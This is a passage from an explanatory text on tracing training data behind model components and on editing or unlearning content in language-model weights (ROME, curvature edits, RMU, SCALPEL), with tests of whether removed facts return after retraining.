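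### Which documents build a circuit?

A concept direction describes what a model represents, but influence functions can also target a component that does part of the computing. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, traced the training data behind induction heads. Attention heads move information between tokens, and induction heads are attention heads that help a model continue a pattern. If the text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, an induction head raises the probability of B. The model that continued "Aunt" with "Sally" was completing such a pattern.

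The method changes the influence formula by replacing the query's loss with a measure of how well the head performs its function on test sequences, and by including only the head's weights in the gradients and curvature. A document scores highly if training on it would improve the head, regardless of its effect on the rest of the model.

Chen and colleagues applied this to four Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million weights. Scoring the entire training run would have taken too much compute, so they scored every sequence only from the period when the induction heads emerged. They then repeated that part of the training, either ignoring the gradients from the highest-ranked sequences (at most 10% of the data) or training on extra copies of them. Ignoring these sequences delayed or weakened the induction heads, and duplicating them made the heads develop faster. Doing the same with randomly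 chosen sequences had almost no effect.

Many of the top-ranked texts were highly repetitive, including XML files, mathematical documents in LaTeX, database entries and a meaningless string that repeated "Aczg". This makes sense for a mechanism that continues patterns, since predicting such texts often requires continuing a pattern. The researchers also had a language model write programs that generate text with similar structures. Adding the generated text raised the heads' scores by about 10–16% in models of all four sizes, which suggests that the structure matters more than the content.

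However, no small set of documents was necessary for the heads to form. The heads eventually reached similar scores whether the researchers removed or duplicated the top-ranked sequences. They continued to develop even when the researchers ignored 95% of the sequences in the critical period, and influential sequences from earlier or later in training worked just as well. The documents affected how quickly the heads formed, but their formation depended on the training data as a whole. Much the same redundancy makes it hard to credit a common fact to one source.

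The experiments covered only simple mechanisms in very small models. For OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, Chen and colleagues inspected the top-ranked texts but did not retrain the models to test the texts' effects. The method also ignores indirect effects. For example, induction heads depend on other heads that record the previous token, so a document might help induction heads by training those other heads.

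In principle, the same approach could be used to trace a single answer by taking the Texas feature from the graph about Dallas and ranking training documents by their influence on it. Chen and colleagues have tried the method on features from sparse autoencoders, but they describe those experiments as preliminary. Kowal and colleagues leave whole circuits for future work. The ranking would show which documents strengthened the Texas feature, but it could miss those that taught the model to connect Texas with Austin, because that connection depends on different weights.

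## How is content edited or cut out of trained weights?

To remove content from a trained model without retraining it, researchers rewrite some of its weights or filter its activations as it runs. They may target one fact, passages the model can reproduce word for word, or everything it has learned about a person or subject.

Many documents influence each weight, so a change that removes some content tends to damage other content. Researchers therefore test the edited model on both a forget set, which is the material the method should remove, and a retain set, which is the material it should leave intact.

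### Where a model recalls a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, which looks for the internal states that matter when a model recalls a fact. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", for example, a GPT model predicts "Seattle". The method runs the model on this prompt three times:

1. In a normal run, the software records all the activations.
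2. In a damaged run, it adds random noise to the input vectors for "Space Needle", so the model loses track of the subject and usually answers wrongly.
3. In a repaired run, it adds the same noise but resets one internal state to its value from the normal run.

The effect of that state is the probability it restores:

$$\text{effect}=P(\text{Seattle}\mid\text{noise, state restored})-P(\text{Seattle}\mid\text{noise})$$

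Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring the output of MLP blocks recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention output recovered only 1.6.

Each token's state can't depend on later tokens, so the model computes its state at the end of "Space Needle" without using "is in downtown". It apparently gathers facts about the Space Needle before the prompt shows which one is relevant. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers take in the subject and output its properties, and that attention in later layers carries these properties to the end of the prompt.

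### Rewriting one fact

If that is right, changing one MLP block should change the fact. An MLP block has two matrices. The first produces the neuron activations, and the second turns them into the block's output. Meng and colleagues treat the second matrix, *W*, as a memory in which the activations are a key *k* and the output *Wk* is the value stored under it. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes *W* so that the key for "Space Needle" returns a value that leads the model to output "Paris".

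To find the key, the software averages the activations at the last token of "Space Needle" over 50 short random openings. To find the new value, it searches for an output vector that makes the model predict "Paris" without changing how it would complete "Space Needle is a". It then calculates the new matrix directly:

$$\hat W=W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Here *k*\* and *v*\* are the chosen key and value. The matrix *C*, estimated from Wikipedia, records which keys occur together in ordinary text, much as *A* does for a layer's inputs in K-FAC. The change to *W* is a single outer product, like one token's contribution to a training step.

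Suppose *W* is the two-by-two identity matrix, so every key returns itself, and all keys count equally, which makes *C* the identity too. To make the key (1, 0) return (0, 1), the output has to change by (−1, 1). The edit is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The key (1, 0) now returns (0, 1), and (0, 1) still returns itself. But the key (0.8, 0.6), which used to return itself, now returns (0, 1.4). It overlaps with the edited key by 0.8, so it receives 0.8 of the change. In the same way, an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris could partly move another landmark with a similar key.

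The matrix *C* determines which keys these side effects change. The formula protects the values of keys the model uses often, which can make the side effects on rare keys larger. If (0.8, 0.6) were extremely common in ordinary text, the formula would replace the row (1, 0) in the edit with approximately (1, −1.33). The common key would then keep its old value, but the rare key (0, 1) would return about (1.33, −0.33).

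Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of false statements paired with true ones. The table shows percentage results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 of them. The first two columns show how often the model assigned a higher probability to the new, false answer than to the true one. The last column shows how often it still assigned a higher probability to the true answer for similar subjects. MEND uses a separate network to predict how the weights should change.

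| Method | Original prompt | Reworded prompt | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on the change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Every editing method in the table could insert the false answer, but only ROME's edits both carried over to reworded prompts and left similar subjects mostly unchanged. After ROME changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model credited him with inventing the first vaccine but still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as an astronomer. MEND's edit made Millikan a medical scientist as well.

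The vaccine is a made-up detail that fits the edit, and Meng and colleagues warn that edited models produce plausible guesses like this. The edits also work in only one direction. Changing the model's location for the Space Needle does not change its answer to a question about Seattle's most famous landmark.

Replacing a fact is also different from removing it. A model retrained without any document about the Space Needle would have no reason to place it in Paris. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, accept an edit as evidence of removal only to the extent that someone has tested for remnants of the old association. CounterFact tests only whether the new answer is more probable than the old one. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) also describes how the edit's single outer product can reveal which layer someone edited.

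ROME edits one fact at a time, and later edits can damage earlier ones. In the two-by-two example, suppose a second edit makes the key (0.8, 0.6) return (1, 0). The key (1, 0) then returns (0.8, −0.12), so the first edit is almost completely lost. One matrix can satisfy both requests, but finding it requires solving for both at once. Later in 2022, Meng and other researchers introduced MEMIT, which calculates many edits together and spreads them over several layers.

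### Does it matter where the fact is?

Meng and colleagues took the success of their edits in the middle layers as support for what tracing had found there, but they compared averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) individually checked 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, could reproduce. ROME and MEMIT usually edit layers between 4 and 9 of this model, but tracing placed many of the facts in other layers.

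ROME worked in almost every layer tested, and its success had little to do with where tracing located the fact. At layer 6, its default, it achieved 99% of the largest possible rise in the false answer's probability, and it achieved more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Within layer 6, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing located there more strongly (a correlation of −0.13), and in most other layers there was almost no relationship. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

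ROME's near-perfect scores leave little variation for causal tracing to explain, so results for other methods and tasks are more informative. Hase and colleagues tested four editing methods on five tasks, including erasing a fact by making the true answer less probable. The choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation in scores on average, yet tracing never explained more than another 3.2%. This is strong evidence against using causal tracing to choose which layer to edit, at least for short factual prompts in models of this size.

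Hase and colleagues suggest that a change in one layer can override information that other layers add to the residual stream. If so, tracing would correctly show where a model happens to recall a fact, but many other layers could also have stored it. Meng and colleagues had already guessed that any of the middle MLP layers could store any given fact. Tracing also helped identify which token to edit, since editing at the last token of the subject works better on average than editing at other tokens. Some researchers now skip tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, applies ROME to the default layer set in a software library.

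Another response is that causal tracing may miss the step that retrieves the fact. It finds states that restore the output, and these could lie anywhere on the path from the subject to the answer. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) instead looked for the MLP layers that retrieve the fact, and fine-tuned only those. They report fewer side effects than when they chose components by their effect on the output, both for facts about athletes and for the CounterFact dataset. Locating a fact may therefore help if it identifies the retrieval step.

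### Suppressing recitation

ROME requires the user to specify which fact to change. Merullo and colleagues tried to stop a model from reciting memorized text with a method that doesn't require a list of the passages. They deleted the parts of the model's weight matrices with the lowest average curvature.

Memorized passages rely more on directions in the weights where the average loss is flat, because a direction that matters to only one passage has little curvature when averaged over all of them. Suppose a model has memorized one of 1,000 passages, and the loss on this passage has a curvature of 100 in a direction no other passage uses. In another direction, which all the passages use, the loss on each has a curvature of 1. Averaged over the 1,000 passages, the curvature is only 0.1 in the first direction but still 1 in the second.

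To make the edit, Merullo and colleagues write a weight matrix as a sum of outer products:

$$W=\sum_{i,j} c_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\top},\qquad \text{curvature of component } (i,j)\approx\lambda_i\mu_j$$

The directions *uᵢ* and *vⱼ* and the numbers λ*ᵢ* and μ*ⱼ* come from K-FAC's two matrices, one for output gradients and one for inputs. The software keeps components in descending order of curvature until they account for 60% of the total curvature, and deletes the rest. If the λ values were 3 and 1 and the μ values 4 and 1, the four components would have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1. The largest accounts for 60% of the total, so the software would delete the other three.

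The edit changed two of the MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 of the 7-billion-weight OLMo-2 model. The calculation requires about 20 million tokens of ordinary text but no list of memorized passages. However, such passages were used to choose which layers to edit.

They compared the edit with BalancedSubnet, an unlearning method from Mansi Sakarvadia and colleagues (2025). BalancedSubnet learns which individual weights to switch off so that the loss rises on a forget set and stays low on other text. A third method uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to delete the components that contribute least to a matrix, without measuring curvature. The table shows how often each model still exactly recited held-out passages from its training data and the last eight tokens of famous quotations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

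| Method | Training passages | Quotations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| SVD edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |

BalancedSubnet had been trained on other passages of the first kind but on no quotations. The curvature edit suppressed recitation of both, which suggests that it disrupts something the model uses for recitation in general. Curvature may not be essential, since the SVD edit did about as well. The difference between the two edits was clearer in a model with 1 billion weights, which still recited 27.7% of the quotations after the curvature edit and 39.6% after the SVD edit.

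A developer who wants a model to recite less in general would prefer the curvature edit, since it also suppresses quotations. A publisher who wants one archive removed has no reason to stop the model from quoting Shakespeare, and the curvature edit cannot be limited to that archive.

The edited models also failed differently. Given the start of a memorized passage, the BalancedSubnet model often just repeated the word "measure", while the model with the curvature edit usually wrote something fluent but different. After "Double, double toil and trouble", the curvature-edited model repeated "toil and trouble" instead of continuing with the fire and the cauldron. It could still continue the preamble to the US Constitution and place the Dursleys of *Harry Potter* in Privet Drive, though it wrongly added that this was in London.

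### What else the curvature edit removes

Recitation was not the only ability to suffer. The table shows scores on other tests, in percent.

| Test | No edit | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 77.9 |
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| Trivia with a source text supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
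| Harder mathematics (MMLU-Pro) | 23.4 | 15.8 | 22.6 |
| Evaluating "true and false" expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |

The model became much worse at recalling facts but could still find them in a text. It kept its ability to reason logically, which improved on some tests. In one word problem about sheep in three cities, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

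Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations for the damage to arithmetic. The model may have memorized the answers to small sums, or it may calculate them with precise mechanisms that it uses for little else and that therefore look flat on average. The results can't distinguish between the two explanations. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a different model, has addition features that work like entries in a memorized table, which would fit either one.

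Accuracy fell less on common facts than on rare ones. It barely changed for relations such as a country and its largest city, but fell by 78% from its original level for companies and their chief executives. This is a problem for removing recited text while keeping knowledge, because facts that appear in few documents seem to depend on the same kind of components as memorized passages.

The edit works better when the memorized content is simply wrong. Merullo and colleagues trained an image classifier with random labels on 10% of its training pictures. Before the edit, it repeated 81.6% of those wrong labels. Afterwards it repeated 3.5% and gave the correct label for 66.5% of the mislabelled pictures. Its accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The classifier had evidently learned to recognize what most of the mislabelled pictures showed, but the memorized labels had kept it from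 giving the correct ones.

### Fine-tuning a subject away

Most requests for removal concern something larger than a fact and more specific than recitation, such as a person or a subject. The usual approach is more training. Xu and colleagues describe a general goal that most such methods share, which is to minimize

$$J(\theta)=\lambda_f\,L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)+\lambda_r\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

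sometimes with a penalty for moving the weights too far. The retain term is usually the ordinary loss on text the model should still handle well. The methods differ mainly in the forget term.

The simplest method, gradient ascent, trains the model to be worse at predicting the forget set by maximizing its loss on that set. Training can easily diverge because the loss has no upper limit. The gradient for each token also contains the factor 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that token. In ordinary training, this factor shrinks the updates as the model learns the token, but in gradient ascent it grows towards 1 as *p* falls, so the updates push hardest when there is almost nothing left to forget.

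Gradient difference adds the retain term to limit the damage, but it is still hard to stop training at the right time. In *Neuralyzing the Trace*, Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026) found that the method destroyed the model's answers on the forget set during the first pass through the data, so they had to save the model every 20 steps to find a usable stopping point. Negative preference optimization (NPO) instead uses a forget term whose effect weakens once the unwanted text has become much less probable than it was originally.

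Researchers often compare these methods on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. They first fine-tune a model on all the authors and then try to make it forget some of them. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports the results below for a forget set of 400 questions. The first column shows how closely the model's wording matched the answers it should have forgotten, so lower means more forgetting. Higher is better in the other two columns. SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO, and UNDIAL trains the model to match a version of its own predictions in which the memorized words are less likely.

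| Method | Forget set | Retain set | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 78.0 | 79.3 | 81.2 |
| Gradient difference | 56.6 | 78.3 | 77.4 |
| NPO | 46.0 | 76.2 | 79.9 |
| SimNPO | 34.5 | 56.0 | 80.3 |
| UNDIAL | 31.7 | 56.3 | 64.2 |

The two methods that removed the most also lost about 23 points on the retain set, which consists of other invented authors. Gradient difference kept almost everything, including much of what it should have removed. Even a perfect method would leave the first column above zero, because the answers of a model that had never seen an author would still share some words with the correct ones.

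The scores also depend on which questions the forget set contains. Cheng and colleagues examined the circuit behind each answer, the connections inside the model that matter most for producing it. They then built easy and hard forget sets by choosing answers whose circuits resembled those of answers that had been easy or hard to remove. The average overlap after unlearning rose from 42.2 to 56.3 for the hard sets and fell to 38.9 for the easy ones. Easy answers relied more on short paths through the early and middle layers, and hard ones on longer paths that ended closer to the output. A method's average score can therefore hide large differences in how well it removes different people's information.

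### Scrambling the model's representations

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), from Nathaniel Li and colleagues (2024), doesn't directly train the model to give different answers. It changes the activations at a chosen layer so that later layers receive useless information about the forbidden subject. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, write its loss as

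$$L=\sum_{t\in\text{forget}}\lVert h_t-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha\sum_{t\in\text{retain}}\lVert h_t-h_t^{\text{old}}\rVert^2$$

averaged over the texts in each set. Here *hₜ* is the activation vector at token *t*. The first sum pulls activations on the forget set towards a random direction *u*, multiplied by a constant *c*. The second holds activations on the retain set close to those of the original model. The number α sets the balance between them.

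Atil and colleagues tested RMU on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They corrected both results for guessing, then multiplied a score for forgetting on WMDP by a score for retained knowledge on MMLU. A model that could only guess on WMDP would score 1 for forgetting. If it also answered 62.5% of MMLU's four-option questions correctly, halfway between guessing and a perfect score, it would score 0.5 for retention and 0.5 overall.

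| Model | No unlearning | RMU | Modified RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

RMU clearly improved the combined score for only one of the four models. Atil and colleagues' modified version compares activation vectors by direction instead of distance, and adjusts α during training. It did better on three models but failed on Llama, where a score of zero implies that general knowledge fell to about the level of guessing. A combined score makes such failures easy to see, but a moderate score doesn't show whether a method removed too little of the target knowledge or damaged too much general knowledge.

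An objective designed for knowledge may also work poorly on behaviour. When Atil and colleagues used the same loss to make models less toxic, toxicity fell by only 2–3%. They found that the activation direction for toxic language changes from layer to layer, so they trained the models to avoid a separate direction in each of nine layers. This reduced toxicity by 6–24%.

### Using features to choose what to remove

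RMU moves all of a forbidden text's activations, including those for grammar and other things the text shares with harmless writing. Sparse autoencoders seem more precise, since they split activations into features that researchers can select individually. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues apply this idea to the weights in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025). They decompose the output vectors of MLP neurons into features and subtract those related to an unwanted concept. They report slightly better removal than leading methods and much less damage to related knowledge.

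Zehavi and colleagues filter the activations instead, leaving the weights unchanged. Their method subtracts the selected features whenever they become active:

$$\tilde h=h-\beta\sum_{q\in S} z_q\,d_q$$

where *S* is the set of features to remove, *z_q* is the coefficient of feature *q*, *d_q* is its direction, and β sets the strength of the filter. The whole question is which features belong in *S*.

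Ordinary sparse autoencoders are poor at isolating what a model knows about one person. They are trained to reconstruct activations accurately, which favors representing whatever varies most. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Zehavi and colleagues found about 329 times as much variation along the three main directions of the background text as along the three main directions left in the forget set after the background's were removed. An autoencoder can therefore leave out what is specific to one author and still reconstruct the activations almost as accurately.

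SCALPEL adds a contrastive objective, which rewards the autoencoder for giving similar features to texts about the same author and different features to other texts. To supply the similar texts, the researchers rewrote the facts about each author as biographies, questions and other formats, then translated the results into other languages and back. They selected features by the ratio of their activity on text about the target author to their activity on background text. For the best five features per author, this ratio averaged 1.9 with an ordinary autoencoder, 4.0 with the contrastive objective, and 24.5 with the full version, which reserves a separate group of features for what is specific to each author.

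When tuning each method on TOFU, Zehavi and colleagues subtracted the model's average probability of correct answers about the authors it was meant to forget from its average for other authors. A model that knew both groups equally well would score 0. The table gives the best score for each method.

| Method | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sparse autoencoder | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.313 |
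| Contrastive sparse autoencoder | 0.528 | 0.532 | 0.518 |
| SCALPEL, full version | 0.526 | 0.533 | 0.517 |
| Gradient difference | 0.509 | 0.517 | 0.527 |
| RMU | 0.531 | 0.526 | 0.524 |

The contrastive objective improved the filter from barely working to matching fine-tuning. The full version's much more selective features brought no further gain on this measure. Interpretability also did not produce better forgetting than RMU, which doesn't identify any features. However, interpretability lets developers see which features they are subtracting and adjust the strength without retraining the model.

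These scores come from tuning, on small models and invented authors whose facts the researchers could list in full. Some of the authors shared features, so removing one could affect another. Because the filter operates outside the weights, the model still contains everything it did before. A company that runs the model on its own servers can keep the filter in place, but anyone with a copy of the weights can run them without it.

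## Is the content gone after it has been removed?

"Removed" can mean that the model no longer gives the content in its answers, that it no longer represents the content internally, or that it behaves like a model that never trained on it. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a similar scale and puts most gradient-based methods at the first level, where the knowledge may still be in the weights.

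A refusal is evidence only of the first outcome, and so is a wrong answer. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948, but a model that reliably picks 1949 because someone trained it to avoid the truth still carries information about the truth. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use this question to define removal more strictly. If *Y* is the right answer, θ the trained weights and *U*(θ) the weights after unlearning, the information is gone only if

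$$I\big(U(\theta);Y\big)=0$$

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another. It is zero when the unlearned weights would have been the same, apart from chance, if the organization had been founded in 1949. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could work out from other knowledge.

### Do the removed facts come back?

Deeb and Roger check indirectly whether the content is gone. They make a model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, retrain it on four fifths of them, and test it on the rest. Because the facts are unrelated, the retraining can't teach the model the held-out ones. If it starts answering questions about them correctly, those facts must still have been in the weights.

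They tried gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly with Llama 3 8B. For facts from pretraining, such as the dates of twentieth-century events, retraining brought accuracy back to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining. Retraining recovered the dates even when they applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the material to be kept fell to 25%, the level of guessing.

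A control experiment with invented birthdays supports this reading. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31.2% on the held-out ones after retraining on the others, so the retraining itself taught it very little about them. The test can show that facts were only hidden, but it can't prove that they were removed, because facts that don't return may be hidden in a way that this retraining doesn't undo.

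Newer methods do much better. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, ran the same test on Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the percentage of correct answers about historical dates before and after retraining on other dates, and the score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge.

| Method | After unlearning | After retraining | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 68.4 | – | 65.1 |
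| RMU | 33.0 | 64.3 | 56.8 |
| RMU + MCU | 30.8 | 54.9 | 52.0 |
| RMU + CIR | 30.7 | 37.4 | 57.1 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7 | 33.7 | 57.2 |

Filip Sondej and Yushi Yang introduced CIR in 2025, and Xiao and colleagues developed MCU themselves. CIR accounts for most of the improvement here. Every version of RMU in the table lowered the model's general knowledge score by at least 7 points.

Both techniques rest on the same explanation of why removal is easy to undo. A model's activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and common unlearning methods mostly change them in the directions of greatest variation. Many texts share these directions, so retraining on some of the facts reverses the change for the others too. In a simplified model of training, the share of the change that *T* steps of retraining reverse is about

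$$1-e^{-c\,\sigma^2 T}$$

where σ² is the variance in that direction and *c* is a constant. If one direction has 100 times the variance of another, the retraining that reverses 95% of the change in the first reverses only 3% in the second. CIR and MCU therefore steer the unlearning away from the high-variance directions. Xiao and colleagues checked whether the choice of directions matters by avoiding 32 random ones instead. On a set of cybersecurity questions, accuracy after retraining was then 37.6%, compared with 31.6% when they avoided the dominant ones. They did not test other ways of recovering the knowledge, such as unusual prompts.

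Content can also return by accident. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a model forget ten of the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark, then fine-tuned it on harmless questions. Fine-tuning on questions about other authors' full names brought back the forgotten names more readily than fine-tuning on questions about the forgotten authors' birthplaces or occupations. With one version of gradient ascent, the questions about birthplaces and occupations restored no names. The sentence pattern apparently mattered more than the subject, which suggests that the model had partly unlearned a way of answering rather than the names. Rewording the forget set in many ways before unlearning made the names less likely to return.

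Some studies instead retrain the model on the whole forget set. *BLADE* (2026) introduces a method that scored 0.970 out of 1 on one TOFU measure of forgetting and retained ability, but reports that the removal became less effective after such retraining. Recovery of this kind is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge, because the retraining teaches the facts again. It helps to compare the result with a model never trained on those facts. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that its method resisted relearning better than gradient ascent or NPO, but less well than a model retrained without the forget set.

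### Networks small enough to read

Researchers can only infer from such tests what unlearning did to a large model's weights. Kodama and colleagues could check directly in small networks, whose weights show which parts of a logical formula each network has learned. They tuned each unlearning method until the network no longer recognized one part of the formula but still recognized the others, so any test of its answers would have shown the removal as successful.

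The table shows how far the weights for the erased part moved, where 0 means no change in direction and 1 means no remaining similarity. It also shows how often the network went back to recognizing the erased part at least 80% of the time after further training on other parts only. The task-vector method trains a copy of the network to be better at the unwanted part, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. Distillation trains a second network to imitate the first, using only the data to be kept.

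| Method | Change in weights | Erased part returned |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 46% of runs |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 83% of runs |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 0% of runs |

Gradient ascent and task vectors left the network's encoding almost intact. During the later training, the weights moved almost straight back towards their original values. Kodama and colleagues think this happens because different parts of the formula share some of the network's structure, so training on one part restores structure that another part uses.

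Distillation held up even when the later training included examples of the erased part alongside the others. This result is more informative than the large change in weights, because a newly trained network may arrange the same knowledge differently. It is unknown whether any of this applies to language models, but it is consistent with Deeb and Roger's results.

### Looking for internal traces

Activation patching gives a partial view inside a language model by copying activations from one model or run into another and recording what changes. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) use three models: the original, an unlearned version, and one trained from the start without the forget set. They copy activations into the original model one layer at a time and measure how much the log-probability of the right answer falls.

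Activations from the model that never saw the forget set lack the fact, so they produce a large fall. If unlearning really erased the fact, activations from the unlearned model should lower the log-probability just as much. The erasure at layer *l* is therefore

$$e_l=\frac{\Delta_l^{\text{unlearned}}}{\Delta_l^{\text{never trained}}}$$

where Δ is the fall and *e* is kept between 0 and 1. The final score averages the layers that hold the fact, giving more weight to those where the fall is larger. In one example the answer was "historical fiction". At layer 13 the two falls were 0.299 and 1.299, so the erasure there was 0.23, and the score over all layers was 0.209.

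An older technique, the logit lens, gave the same example a score of 0.801. It uses the model's own output layer to translate each layer's activations into words. Unlearning had apparently shifted the activations so that the output layer could no longer decode them, but the later layers of the original model still could.

Training a model to answer "I don't know" barely affected what it represented. One such model scored 0.076 overall, with 0.624 on yes-or-no questions and 0.038 on book titles. The difference may arise because "I don't know" contradicts a "yes" but is unrelated to a title.

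Lee and colleagues found that a score of 0.77 best separated models trained with the forget set from those trained without it. They used other measures to pick the best version of each of eight unlearning methods, and only two of these versions scored above 0.77. AltPO, which trains the model to prefer plausible alternative answers, scored 0.816. UNDIAL scored 0.871 but did badly on tests that use a model's outputs to judge whether it trained on a given text.

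The experiments used TOFU's invented authors, and the comparison of methods used a model with 1 billion weights. The score also can't distinguish clean erasure from general damage, because scrambled activations lower the log-probability too.

### Rebuilding a fact from its neighbours

Even if a fact is completely gone, the model may be able to infer it from other facts it knows. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Ron and Ginny Weasley in *Harry Potter*. A model that has forgotten they are siblings may still know that Arthur is the father of both.

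The researchers mapped such chains of reasoning for 100 facts about the novels in each of two models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B. They then compared three forget sets: the target facts alone, the targets with every supporting fact they had found, and the targets with a smaller selection of supporting facts. The smaller selection is a minimum cut, the lowest-weight set of facts that breaks every chain. If the only chains run through Arthur and Molly, each chain needs two facts about that parent, and forgetting either one breaks it. The selection is weighted toward the facts about which the model is least confident.

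The table gives the results for NPO with a term that protects other knowledge. The "broken" columns show how far the chains weakened, from 0 to 1. A chain scores 1 if the model gets any of its facts wrong. Otherwise the score depends on the least certain fact, so a fall in confidence in that fact from 0.8 to 0.4 scores 0.5. The "kept" columns show the share of answers about other nearby facts that stayed the same.

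| Facts removed | Qwen: broken | Qwen: kept | Gemma: broken | Gemma: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Targets and selected support | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.583 | 0.844 |
| Targets and all support | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.999 | 0.196 |

Removing all the support destroyed most of Gemma's knowledge of nearby facts. With plain gradient ascent, its scores on nearby facts and general reasoning both fell to zero. Removing only the selected support avoided most of this damage but left many chains usable.

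These scores measure whether the facts needed for an inference remain, not whether the model makes the inference. Wang and colleagues also chose the facts with the most supporting chains, which should be the hardest to remove. An unlearned model that infers the relation between Ron and Ginny from their parents may match a retrained model exactly and still disappoint someone who wanted the fact to be unavailable.

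### Deleting data and preventing an output

This conflict is the main subject of *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, by Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024). They argue that researchers use "unlearning" for two different aims, and that achieving one does not guarantee the other. Removal takes the effect of particular training data out of a model, while suppression keeps particular content out of its outputs.

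Suppression alone leaves the information in the weights, as the relearning tests show. But making a model match one that never trained on the content doesn't guarantee suppression either, because models generalize from other data. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, so its training set contains no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw a recognizable Mickey because the set includes people's own photographs, for example from Disney World. Likewise, a model retrained without someone's medical records might use what it learned from similar people to infer that person's health status if a user supplies an address and other details.

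Developers could delete more data, but it is hard to know where to stop. To prevent pictures of Spiderman, they might delete photographs of people in Spiderman costumes, then comic books, and eventually anything red and blue. A filter has to recognize Spiderman to block him, so a system that never displays the character may have to contain a detailed description of him.

Bogen and colleagues also doubt that controlling a model's outputs can control what people do with them, because someone can use a harmless answer for a harmful purpose. Unlearning may still be useful, but their argument shows that success at one aim is not evidence of success at the other, so anyone who promises "unlearning" should say which aim they mean.

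### Knowledge that should have stayed

Trying to suppress more content can also damage harmless knowledge. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) looked for such damage by generating questions, some close to the removed content and some further from it. In the worst case, the unlearned model gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies to 98.7% of the test questions that the original model could answer. The researchers designed these questions to find failures, so the figure is not an error rate for everyday use. But the same kinds of model did well on standard benchmarks, which shows that severe damage can go unnoticed.

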